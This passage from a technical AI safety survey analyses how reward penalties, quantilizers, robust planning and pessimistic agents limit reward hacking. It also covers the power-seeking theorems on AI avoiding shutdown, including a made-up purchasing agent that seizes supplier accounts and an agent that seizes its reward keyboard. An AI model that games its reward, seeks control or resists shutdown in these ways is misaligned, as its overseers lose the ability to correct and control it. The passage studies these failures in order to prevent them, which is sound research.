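The true errors fit within the quantilizer's budget but far exceed the KL budget. When errors exceed the KL budget, the guarantee weakens by β·log Σ ρ(a)·exp(Δ(a)/β), which is about 98 here. Raising β to about 32 would reduce this to 1, but the agent would then choose skilled 10.8% of the time, barely more than the human buyers' 9.9%. A KL penalty suits errors whose size falls quickly with their probability, so it fails against the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

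The χ² penalty has an adversary too. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let it pick any true reward that has correlation c with the proxy under the reference policy. To see what it can do, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, and call the rescaled proxy P. The true reward must then have the form

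cP + √(1 − c²)·N,

where N also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The adversary controls only N. It does the most damage by making N low wherever the agent goes more often than the reference does, except insofar as P already accounts for the difference. In the worst case, the gain in true reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations, is

c·E_π[P] − √(1 − c²)·√(χ² − E_π[P]²).

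Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a penalty that uses all of χ². Liu and colleagues subtract the part of the departure that follows the proxy, which the adversary can't exploit.

In the purchasing example, both penalties lead to the same policy, with a takeover rate of 2.3%. The policy's density ratios rise linearly with proxy reward, so the second square root is zero and the adversary has no effect. The formula guarantees a gain of 0.32 in average true value over the human buyers, which equals the actual gain. The company would again need a good estimate of the correlation.

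Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five test environments. They also offer a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which lets designers see which feature weights would hurt the policy most. Their adversary is unconstrained where the reference policy never goes and can make the reward there arbitrarily low, so the guarantee covers only policies that avoid those places.

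*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) makes a similar case for χ² in training on human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical.

### An adversary that changes what happens

Model pessimism fits the same scheme with a different kind of adversary. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single known model with an uncertainty set of possible ones, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

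max over π of min over M in the set of J(π; M, R).

The adversary, which this literature usually calls Nature, chooses the transitions that hurt the agent most. The scoring rule R stays fixed.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that ordinary penalties on a policy protect only against uncertain rewards. If the reward vector in each state can be off by a distance of up to α, the worst case is the same as subtracting α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities in that state. Uncertain transitions require a further penalty,

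α_P·γ·‖v‖·‖π‖,

where α_P is the size of the uncertainty about transitions and v is the vector of values of all states. An error in predicting the next state matters more when much value is at stake, so this penalty depends on the agent's own value estimates, which the first one does not.

The result is useful in practice because solving the game directly is slow. On a grid of 25 squares, evaluating one policy took 54.8 seconds with a standard robust method and 0.02 seconds with the penalties.

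A penalty can protect against uncertain rewards without preventing takeovers. The penalty α‖π‖ has no reference policy and is smallest when all actions are equally likely. As α grows, the purchasing agent would approach a 25% chance of each plan, including takeover, with an average true value of −21.75. The adversary for this penalty treats an error about routine orders as no less plausible than one about seizing the accounts. The KL, χ² and quantilizer adversaries do better only because the reference distribution determines where errors can be large. Laidlaw and colleagues add that in realistic cases a proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, so assuming a fixed maximum error doesn't describe the problem well.

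An uncertainty penalty reduces reward by subtracting λu from r, and it differs from other reductions in what limits its size. In MOPO, λu is at least as large as the most reward, measured by R, that the agent could lose because the model predicts transitions wrongly. Those errors could lead to any next state within the model's uncertainty, but R still determines the loss. The model has little uncertainty about what follows a takeover, and the likely outcomes are all cheap, punctual deliveries, none of which has a low reward under R. The penalty therefore gives the agent little reason to avoid a takeover.

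Guo, Shao and Geng, in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, object to turning uncertainty about transitions into a penalty on reward. The next state may be uncertain even though events would unfold much the same way from each candidate, and the penalty would still discourage the action. Guo and colleagues instead set up a game with alternating moves. After each action, N candidate transitions are drawn from the agent's beliefs, and an opponent picks the kth worst for the agent. With N = k = 1, this is ordinary averaging over beliefs, and raising N with k fixed makes the agent more pessimistic. The method clearly beat earlier ones on 9 of 18 D4RL datasets and was competitive on the others.

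This more exact form of model pessimism gives less accidental protection against power-seeking. Suppose the purchasing agent can't tell which supplier would complain first after a takeover, but expects cheap deliveries in every case. If this uncertainty raised u to 3, the usual penalty would make the agent choose skilled. The opponent in Guo and colleagues' method couldn't lower the agent's score by choosing among outcomes that all score the same, so the agent would go ahead with the takeover.

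### When the agent also learns the reward

Agents often have to learn the reward function from data too. Ni and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning with a single unknown function that gives both the reward and the next state. A conservative method then plans for the worst function consistent with the dataset. Derman and colleagues' theorem also covers uncertainty about both rewards and transitions, because its two penalties add up.

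How much this helps depends on what the recorded rewards measure. Suppose the company's records contain the proxy reward, calculated from prices and delivery dates. Every function that agrees with the data must then give a recorded takeover its proxy reward of 12, so Nature can't lower it, and more records only make the agent more certain of that value.

Now suppose managers rate purchases by their true value, and the agent trains several reward models on the ratings. A thousand rated purchases would include one takeover on average, and with a probability of 37% none at all. The reward models might then disagree about takeovers, and a fairly small disagreement would be enough to make the agent switch from takeover to skilled. With λ = 5, it switches when u exceeds 1.3, so the disagreement would have to add only 0.8 to the 0.5 from uncertain transitions. With 100,000 ratings, about a hundred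 of them for takeovers, the agent could learn that a takeover is worth −100. More data would still reduce the agent's caution, but it would no longer need it because its objective would be right.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a learned reward model that generalizes well to situations like those people rated should correlate with the true reward there, but can be wrong by any amount elsewhere. They consider their problem fundamentally different from offline reinforcement learning, where the difficulty is missing data rather than a misspecified reward. They leave open whether offline methods could still prevent reward hacking.

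### Whether a penalized maximizer is mild

A quantilizer is designed to stop short of the maximum. An uncertainty-penalized planner instead takes the arg max of r − λu, so it may be an ordinary optimizer with a different objective rather than a mild optimizer.

Whether a planner maximizes something doesn't determine whether its optimization is mild. By Husain and colleagues' theorem, even a policy that stays close to a reference under a KL penalty is optimal for some reward function. That function may make every plan equally good, as in the purchasing example, so it doesn't explain why the agent picks one policy over another. A more useful test is how the agent behaves when it searches more widely or its model improves. A quantilizer never gives a plan more than 1/q times its reference probability, however many plans it considers from the same reference distribution and however accurate its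 model is. A penalized planner that searches more widely is more likely to find plans whose u is too small. As its model improves, u shrinks toward zero and it becomes an ordinary maximizer, so with a perfect model of car painting it would go on optimizing to the twentieth decimal place.

The planner is thus mild only about plans whose results it can't predict. This could still be valuable if most extreme plans are also unfamiliar, which seems likely for an agent with a poor model and less likely for a capable one.

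Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar distinction. It discusses three kinds of "limited optimization" that might prevent failures even when overseers can't detect bad behavior during training. Satisficers and quantilizers limit the amount of optimization, on the theory that exploiting a reward takes more optimization than doing the task as intended. Robust decision rules limit the agent's certainty. Under minimax regret, for example, the agent acts as if an adversary will pick the world in which it falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. Shorter planning horizons stop training from rewarding elaborate plans that produce results only much later. An uncertainty penalty fits best with the robust decision rules.

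Shah and colleagues do not expect satisficers and quantilizers to be cost-effective, because they restrict an agent's planning equally whether or not a plan is dangerous. The purchasing example doesn't show this, since a good plan makes up nearly all of the buyers' top tenth. Suppose instead that the company's best option were an honest contract worth 100 that its buyers would think of once in a million decisions. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer would choose it once in 100,000 decisions. A planner with an uncertainty penalty would choose it every time if the model could predict the results well. This objection therefore applies less to uncertainty penalties, because they leave the agent free wherever its model is good, but that is also why they don't stop a takeover.

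Shah and colleagues also expect the purest forms of robust decision rules to be expensive, but they think researchers may be able to make them less so while keeping the safety benefits. Most of these methods had not been tried in frontier AI systems when Shah and colleagues wrote. They name one exception, short-horizon training with approval, which is the method of *MONA* (2025). This method rewards each step only for its near-term results and for whether a trusted overseer approves of it as part of a sensible plan. For example, an agent that writes both software and the tests for it gets no credit for writing tests that its later code can easily pass.

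*MONA* also criticizes the alternative of staying close to a safe policy, because the measure of distance has no connection to risk and is hard to tune. For the purchasing agent, for example, raising takeovers from 0.1% to 2.4% and scaling the other plans down in proportion moves the policy only 0.05 nats from the safe one, but lowers the average true value by 2.4. Always choosing skilled moves it 2.3 nats and raises the average true value by 2.8. *MONA* criticizes quantilization, another alternative, because it is difficult to judge what is "good enough".

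Demski and Garrabrant raise two further problems with quantilizers. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly all at once. And a quantilizer that builds new agents or improves itself has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a limit on training instead, since developers can't know in advance at what point further optimization will do harm or a system will escape control. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or use a model too small to be optimized beyond a certain point.

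### Combining the limits

Since an uncertainty penalty stops glitch and a reference distribution restrains takeover, a designer can use both. With a KL penalty on top of the uncertainty penalty, the best policy for a single decision is

π(a) ∝ ρ(a)·exp((r(a) − λu(a))/β).

With λ = 5 and β = 2, the purchasing agent behaves as follows.

| Plan | Reference probability | Penalized score | Probability |
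|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Skilled | 0.098999 | 5.5 | 15.2% |
| Takeover | 0.001 | 9.5 | 1.1% |
| Glitch | 0.000001 | −50 | almost 0 |

Alone, the uncertainty penalty led to a takeover every time, and the KL penalty led to glitch 99.98% of the time.

The combination also has a rare-event bound that takes account of both rarity and unfamiliarity. Let s be the highest penalized score of any plan in E, and S the average penalized score under the reference. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is at least exp(S/β), because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. Therefore

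P(E) ≤ ρ(E)·exp((s − S)/β).

A plan's score falls as u rises, so an event becomes unlikely if it is rare, the model is unsure of it, or both. For takeover, s is 9.5 and S is 4.6, which gives a bound of 1.16%. The actual probability is 1.13%.

Yet the company would still do better to copy its buyers. The average true value is 4.27, compared with 5.19 for the reference, and no β beats the reference while λ stays at 5. This is partly because the uncertainty penalty removes two of the three points by which skilled beats routine, but none of takeover's lead over skilled. A quantilizer that ranks plans by penalized score does much better. With q = 0.1, it chooses skilled 99% of the time, takeover 1% and glitch never, for an average true value of 6.92. The plain quantilizer gets the same average, because it chose glitch only once in 100,000 decisions and glitch does little harm.

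The adversaries explain the difference between the two combinations. If u covers the model's errors and the objective's errors fit within the KL budget, true value is at least

E_π[r − λu] − β·KL(π‖ρ).

For the policy in the table, this comes to 4.65, more than the 4.27 the company actually gets. The guarantee fails because an error of 112 on takeover is far too large for the KL budget. The corresponding guarantee for the quantilizer subtracts k/q, where k is now the average objective error of 0.112. This gives a lower bound of 4.42, which holds.

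## What the power-seeking theorems imply for limited planners

The purchasing agent seizes the supplier accounts because its objective rewards the results, but other objectives might not. Several theorems concern how common the incentive to gain control is across possible objectives, and some apply to agents that don't maximize.

### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power for Markov decision processes in which the reward depends only on the state. Let V*(s; R) be the highest expected return that any policy can earn from state s under the reward function R. If V* is high for many different reward functions, an agent in s can achieve many different goals. The definition therefore takes an average over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

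POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s; R) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. After shutdown, an agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. With nine such states, its power is 0.9. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

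These figures depend on D. If D contained only a reward function that gives reward for being shut down, shutdown would have the most power of any state. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on picking a convenient D, so they used a counting argument.

### Counting permuted reward functions

In the power-seeking theorems, a reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions made by permuting its values among the states. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions support it as contradict it.

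*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of these assignments and a fruit does in the other four, so a maximizer stays alive in those four.

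The proof works by swapping utilities between outcomes. If death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each utility assignment that favors death therefore yields two that favor survival, and no two death-favoring assignments yield the same one.

Turner and colleagues use such swaps to prove two main results. The first concerns an agent choosing between actions that each lead to a region it can enter in no other way. If region A offers a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do in region B, entering A is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. The second concerns agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. That average depends only on where they end up, and for most reward functions they don't end up in any given state where they could stay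 forever. Models often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so in these models avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

An action that gives an agent more power can be optimal for fewer reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. Power is an average over reward functions, so large gains on a few of them can raise it, but the number of reward functions that favor an action depends on something closer to a median.

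### Rules that don't maximize

These results concern optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli prove that optimality isn't necessary, so mild optimization may not avoid the problem. They call a decision rule retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if permuting its inputs, such as the utilities, can change its choice from an outcome in the first set to one in the second. If there are n suitable permutations, the rule favors the second set on at least n times as many inputs as it favors the first.

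Their theorem covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger, and let φ be a swap that turns A into part of B. Write P(X | r) for the probability that the agent picks an outcome in X when the utilities are r. Relabeling the outcomes and the utilities together changes nothing of substance, so P(φX | φr) = P(X | r). If the agent favors A under r, then

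P(B | φr) ≥ P(A | r) > P(B | r) ≥ P(A | φr),

and it favors B after the swap.

Maximizers, utility minimizers and Boltzmann choice all satisfy this condition. Boltzmann choice is the best policy under a KL penalty when the reference distribution is uniform. The theorem also covers best-of-N sampling. In the Pac-Man example with β = 1, a Boltzmann agent survives with a probability of at least 99.3% in four permutations and with a probability of 0.7% in the other two. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 survives for certain in two permutations and half the time in the other four. Its tendency to survive is weaker, but in no permutation is it more likely to die than to survive.

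Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for quantilizers, but they assume a uniform reference distribution over the options. Their version of best-of-N also draws uniformly. None of these results applies to a quantilizer whose reference distribution gives more probability to more trusted outcomes, which is the kind that proponents of quantilizers have in mind.

### An uncertainty penalty breaks the symmetry

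Neither paper analyzes uncertainty penalties. The argument that follows is an original derivation, with made-up penalties and reference probabilities.

A penalized planner maximizes r(a) − w(a), where w(a) = λu(a) is the penalty for outcome a. Relabeling everything together still changes nothing:

P(φX | φr, φw) = P(X | r, w).

But the theorem's count permutes only the utilities. How well a world model predicts an outcome doesn't depend on how much the outcome is worth, so w stays fixed. The chain of inequalities then needs P(φX | φr, w) = P(X | r, w), which holds for every r if the swap leaves the penalties unchanged but can fail otherwise.

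If we replace death with shutdown and the two fruits with two outcomes that require staying on, a maximizer without a penalty stays on in four of the six permutations. Now add a penalty of 6 to both staying-on outcomes to reflect the model's uncertainty about them. An outcome worth 10 then scores 4, which is less than 5 but more than 0, so the agent stays on only if shutdown is worth 0. This happens in two of the six permutations. If the penalty falls on shutdown instead, shutdown scores at most 4. One of the other outcomes is always worth at least 5, so the agent stays on in all six.

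The agent's choice depends only on d, the penalty for staying on minus the penalty for shutdown. The agent stays on in six permutations if d is below −5, in four if it is between −5 and 5, in two if it is between 5 and 10, and in none if it is above 10. Penalties that differ by less than 5 therefore have no effect.

More generally, the maximizer's tendency to stay on persists whenever the penalty for shutdown is at least as large as the penalty for every other outcome. Suppose shutdown has the best score under some assignment of utilities. If shutdown and another outcome swap utilities, the other outcome scores at least as high as shutdown did before, and the agent chooses to stay on. An uncertainty penalty can therefore reduce the number of permutations that favor staying on only if the model's uncertainty is greater for some way of staying on than for shutdown.

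Applying the theorem to the complete scores r − w would restore the old majority, but only by permuting the model's uncertainty along with the utilities. This treats an outcome as if it could become harder to predict because the designers valued it differently, so the count would no longer describe one agent with one world model under different objectives.

In practice, the sign of d depends on the data. Shutdown seems easier to predict than a long period of activity, because the agent does nothing afterward and there is less room for error. But logs from a machine that nobody ever switched off contain no shutdowns, so an ensemble trained on them could disagree about what follows one.

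### An uneven reference distribution

A trusted reference distribution also stays fixed while the utilities move between outcomes, so it breaks the symmetry too. Suppose it gives shutdown a probability of 0.98 and each of the two staying-on outcomes 0.01. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer has a 20% probability of staying on if shutdown is worth 0, because the two better outcomes fill a fifth of the top tenth. That probability falls to 10% if shutdown is worth 5 and to zero if it is worth 10.

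The table compares the planners. Each of the three middle columns covers two permutations and gives the probability of staying on.

| Planner | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 5 | Shutdown worth 0 | Permutations that favor staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 6 |
| Penalty of 6 on both staying-on outcomes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 of 6 |
| Penalty of 6 on shutdown | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6 of 6 |
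| Quantilizer, q = 0.1, uniform reference | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1, uneven reference | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0 of 6 |
| KL penalty, β = 2, uneven reference | 0.1% | 11% | 62% | 2 of 6 |

The quantilizer stays on with probability at most 0.02/q for any utility function, not just permutations of 10, 5 and 0, so this bound doesn't require counting permutations. The other limits depend on the size of the utilities. If every utility doubles, the KL-penalized agent and the planner with a penalty of 6 on both staying-on outcomes each favor staying on in four permutations, but the quantilizer's behavior doesn't change.

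A small q can still make the quantilizer's limit too loose. If q is below 0.04, the quantilizer favors staying on when shutdown is worth 0. If q is below 0.02, it also does so when shutdown is worth 5, so it favors staying on in four of the six permutations, as the maximizer does. The reference distribution can also favor staying on. If it gives shutdown a probability of only 0.01 and splits the rest equally, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 stays on at least 90% of the time in every permutation. Records of people who almost never stopped a process halfway could produce such a distribution.

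The protection also makes the agent less useful. With the first reference distribution, the quantilizer shuts down 80% of the time even when shutdown is the worst outcome and the designers want the agent to work. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can learn many different tasks. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which DQN, an early learning algorithm, couldn't find its way out of the first room. None of the rewards they consider could make it leave, whereas an algorithm that explores well would go wherever the rewards were. A reference distribution that makes an agent usually shut down, whatever its objective, makes it less retargetable in the same sense, and therefore both safer and less useful.

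### Whether trained systems have random goals

Counting permutations gives each one equal weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't create a bad incentive to seek power. They prove their results for optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, although they expect the main conclusions to generalize.

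*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers how training narrows the range of goals. It defines the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belonged to the set. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

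Rewards in states that the agent never visited in training don't affect its behavior in training, so a reward function that is compatible with training stays compatible when those rewards are permuted. Krakovna and Kramar place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but the other reward repeatedly, so with a high enough discount factor, an agent that would have shut down before the swap carries on after it. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 99% if n is 99.

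The paper lists the theorem's assumptions and calls for work on how likely each is to hold. The agent must learn a goal, and that goal must be drawn at random from those compatible with its training. Rewards can't be negative, so the agent can never avoid a loss by shutting down. The agent must also be unable to get from the new state back to any state from training. The random draw matters most to the argument, because a training process might favor some compatible goals over others, and the theorem doesn't specify which.

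The new states are all outside the training data, so an uncertainty penalty would be large for continuing to operate. But Krakovna and Kramar also place the shutdown state outside the data, so the penalty would apply to shutdown too, and the result would again depend on the difference between the two penalties. The quantilizer's limit requires no assumption about which goal training produces, provided the reference distribution is still trustworthy in the new situation.

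Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting permutations of an agent's values does not show how the agent will behave. An agent acts on its own values, so the count matters only if it could easily have ended up with the permuted ones. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Listing more crimes, such as blackmail and murder, adds many permutations in which crime is best, but does not make the person more likely to commit one. Similarly, a capable system trained on reasonably good data might be far from having values on which it would rather cause grievous harm than be shut down.

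Thorstad also thinks that systems that understand language are less likely to have goals wrong enough to cause a catastrophe. Known cases of agents learning the wrong goal come mostly from simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignored the chests they opened. When GPT-4o was asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. But a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do under pressure to succeed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior. Its good behavior would then earn a high reward in training, which would reinforce the misaligned goals.

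In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith considers a related objection, that developers who actively try might find it easy enough to train systems not to seek power, whereas human evolution involved no such effort. He thinks this is a real possibility, but still expects systems that plan strategically toward problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default, because power is useful for those objectives whatever the systems' history.

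### What counts as one outcome

Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it, so the danger would have an easy technical fix. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has sympathy for this second answer, but if it is right, we can't infer much from the number of states about how an agent would treat ordinary shutdown either.

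The made-up example shows the same problem. If shutdown came in four distinguishable forms and all six outcomes had different utilities, a maximizer would stay on in only a third of the permutations.

The uniform-reference condition has this weakness too. If a designer divides shutdown into 98 forms and keeps the two staying-on outcomes, a uniform distribution over these 100 outcomes gives shutdown a total probability of 0.98, just as the uneven reference did. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem now applies to the quantilizer, and it establishes a tendency toward shutdown, because that is the larger set. So whether a reference distribution is uniform depends on how the designer divides the outcomes, and choosing a finer or coarser description of shutdown can't settle whether an agent will resist it.

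### How much power an agent would seek

Even an agent that seeks power may seek only a little. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

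According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also finds that very capable agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* mentions another of Gallow's arguments, that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent toward certain choices and don't guarantee them. The paper tries to avoid choosing a distribution over goals by deriving the direction of the incentive from other premises. It concedes that knowing this direction without the incentive's magnitude is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

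Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. His setting is a finite decision tree, and the agent may have any utility function over the final outcomes, so he doesn't need to assume that goals are sums of rewards over time. He models ignorance of an agent's goals with a random utility function that favors no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of preferences. One position gives more power than another if it makes available every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and more. He proves that an agent with such a utility function is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

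Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are three outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the others at 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects a value of 1 from the first position and 0.8 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. An easily satisfied agent wants the power to prevent a few bad outcomes, while a demanding one wants the power to bring about a few good ones. To predict which position an agent will choose, we therefore need to know something about its goals.

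The exception is power that is nearly absolute. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty could do well by almost any utility function, so Tarsney expects most maximizers to find such power tempting unless their alternatives are already very good or they would have to give up a lot to get it. He thinks we may learn little about behavior from the theorems in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything. One agent's power, in his sense, also needn't reduce anyone else's. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever another suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. One agent's power does tend to limit another's when they want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the conditions for this to future work.

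## How uncertainty penalties change the incentive to gain control

An uncertainty penalty can weaken an agent's incentive to gain control in some cases and strengthen it in others. An agent that takes control of something for the first time has no experience of what follows, so the penalty could discourage it from doing so, even if nobody had told it that taking control was wrong. But people can also make the agent's situation unfamiliar, and taking control is one way to stop them.

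### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes a very general argument for restraint. The aim is an agent that avoids disasters its designers can't describe in advance. Like AIXI, the agent is an idealized Bayesian learner with a large set of world models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The paper doesn't assume that the current state contains all the relevant information, or that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

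At each step, the agent updates the probability of every model, then keeps the most probable ones, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models it kept. This is the game against Nature from robust planning, except that Nature must pick a model the agent finds fairly probable. A β closer to 1 includes more models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

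Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy that the designers know is safe. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

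Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes. In a toy example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter also argue, though only informally, that they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform human mentors on many complex tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

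### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The safety result concerns any event E that has not happened yet. Let T be the true environment, as before, and let T_E be a copy of T that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. If w(T_E) is the probability that the agent assigns to this copy at the start, then with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(T_E),

the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. Either the mentor takes that action or E never happens.

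The proof relies on T_E and T making the same predictions until E happens, which keeps the ratio of their probabilities constant until then. The probability of the true model, T, can fall by bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. The same limit applies to T_E before E happens, because its probability stays proportional to T's.

The models the agent leaves off its list have a total probability below 1 − β, so T_E stays on the list as long as its probability is above 1 − β. While T_E is on the list, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it asks the mentor.

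For example, a β of 0.99999 leaves at most a 1% chance that the agent will be the first to cause an event whose T_E starts with a probability of at least 1/1,000. The same calculation covers all such events at once, so the designers don't have to list them. If T_E starts with a probability of one in a billion, β must be within one hundred-billionth of 1 for the same 1% limit. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make every choice at first, which can greatly raise the agent's confidence in the true model before it acts alone.

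The theorem assumes that the agent's set of models contains the true environment and also T_E for every event that the guarantee is to cover. To arrange this, Cohen and Hutter include every world model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. The guarantee then covers events that a program can recognize within similar but tighter time limits. The theorem also assumes that the true reward stays above some positive minimum, although the agent still considers a reward of zero possible.

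As a corollary, with the same probability, an unprecedented event is of no instrumental use to the agent, because once the agent causes one, every plan has a worst-case value of zero. If seizing the supplier accounts would be unprecedented, the agent has no reason to do it as a step toward something else.

This protection can extend to errors in the objective because the world models predict rewards as well as events. MOPO's penalty leaves the scoring rule R fixed, but Cohen and Hutter's agent can be uncertain whether rewards will continue after a takeover. In their example, a person enters the agent's reward at a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, so the agent should seize the keyboard. In another, the reward is how satisfied the operators are, so seizing the keyboard would be a bad idea. Both models fit the past data. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize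 the keyboard to find out which model is right, but a pessimistic agent that keeps both models judges the seizure by the less favorable one. Cohen and Hutter warn that this argument is informal and needs more rigor before anyone relies on it.

Nobody can run the agent as Cohen and Hutter define it, because calculating the probabilities of so many models is intractable. The method is practical only when the set of models is very simple. They hope that approximations would keep the same properties, but they don't prove that any practical one does.

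### When a takeover has a precedent

The theorem covers only the first time an event happens. In the made-up purchasing example, human buyers seize the supplier accounts on average once in every 1,000 decisions. If they act as mentors for 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one takeover is 63%, and after 5,000 decisions it is 99.3%. If rewards continue after a takeover, the agent's data show that a takeover doesn't end all reward. If the recorded reward was the proxy reward, the agent also has evidence that takeovers produce high reward, and the guarantee no longer applies to them.

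The theorem may still apply to larger takeovers. If buyers have only seized one supplier's account, seizing every supplier's account at once would be unprecedented. But almost anything is unprecedented if we describe it narrowly enough. The company's 10,001st routine order has never happened before either, and a model in which that order ends all reward fits the evidence just as well as one in which a takeover does. For any fixed β, fewer than 1/(1 − β) models can have a probability above 1 − β, so the agent can't treat every new event as dangerous. Its prior determines which ones it does. The theorem is useful only if that prior makes reward more likely to end with a real disaster than with an ordinary order.

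The guarantee also applies only to the action that completes the event. In the coin example, an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. The theorem allows this as long as the mentor makes the choice that brings the observer to 99%.

Under a further corollary, if a program can work out which actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes them either. This resembles BEAR's support limit and, like it, does not rule out actions the mentor takes only rarely.

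### An incentive to stay within the data

With an uncertainty penalty, the value of a state includes every penalty the agent expects to incur later. The agent therefore has reason to avoid familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar situations, and to act now to keep its future familiar.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that this incentive is common to a large class of methods. Let c(s,a) be 1 if the data contain no example of action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem

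maximize the expected return under the given reward, subject to an expected discounted sum of c equal to zero.

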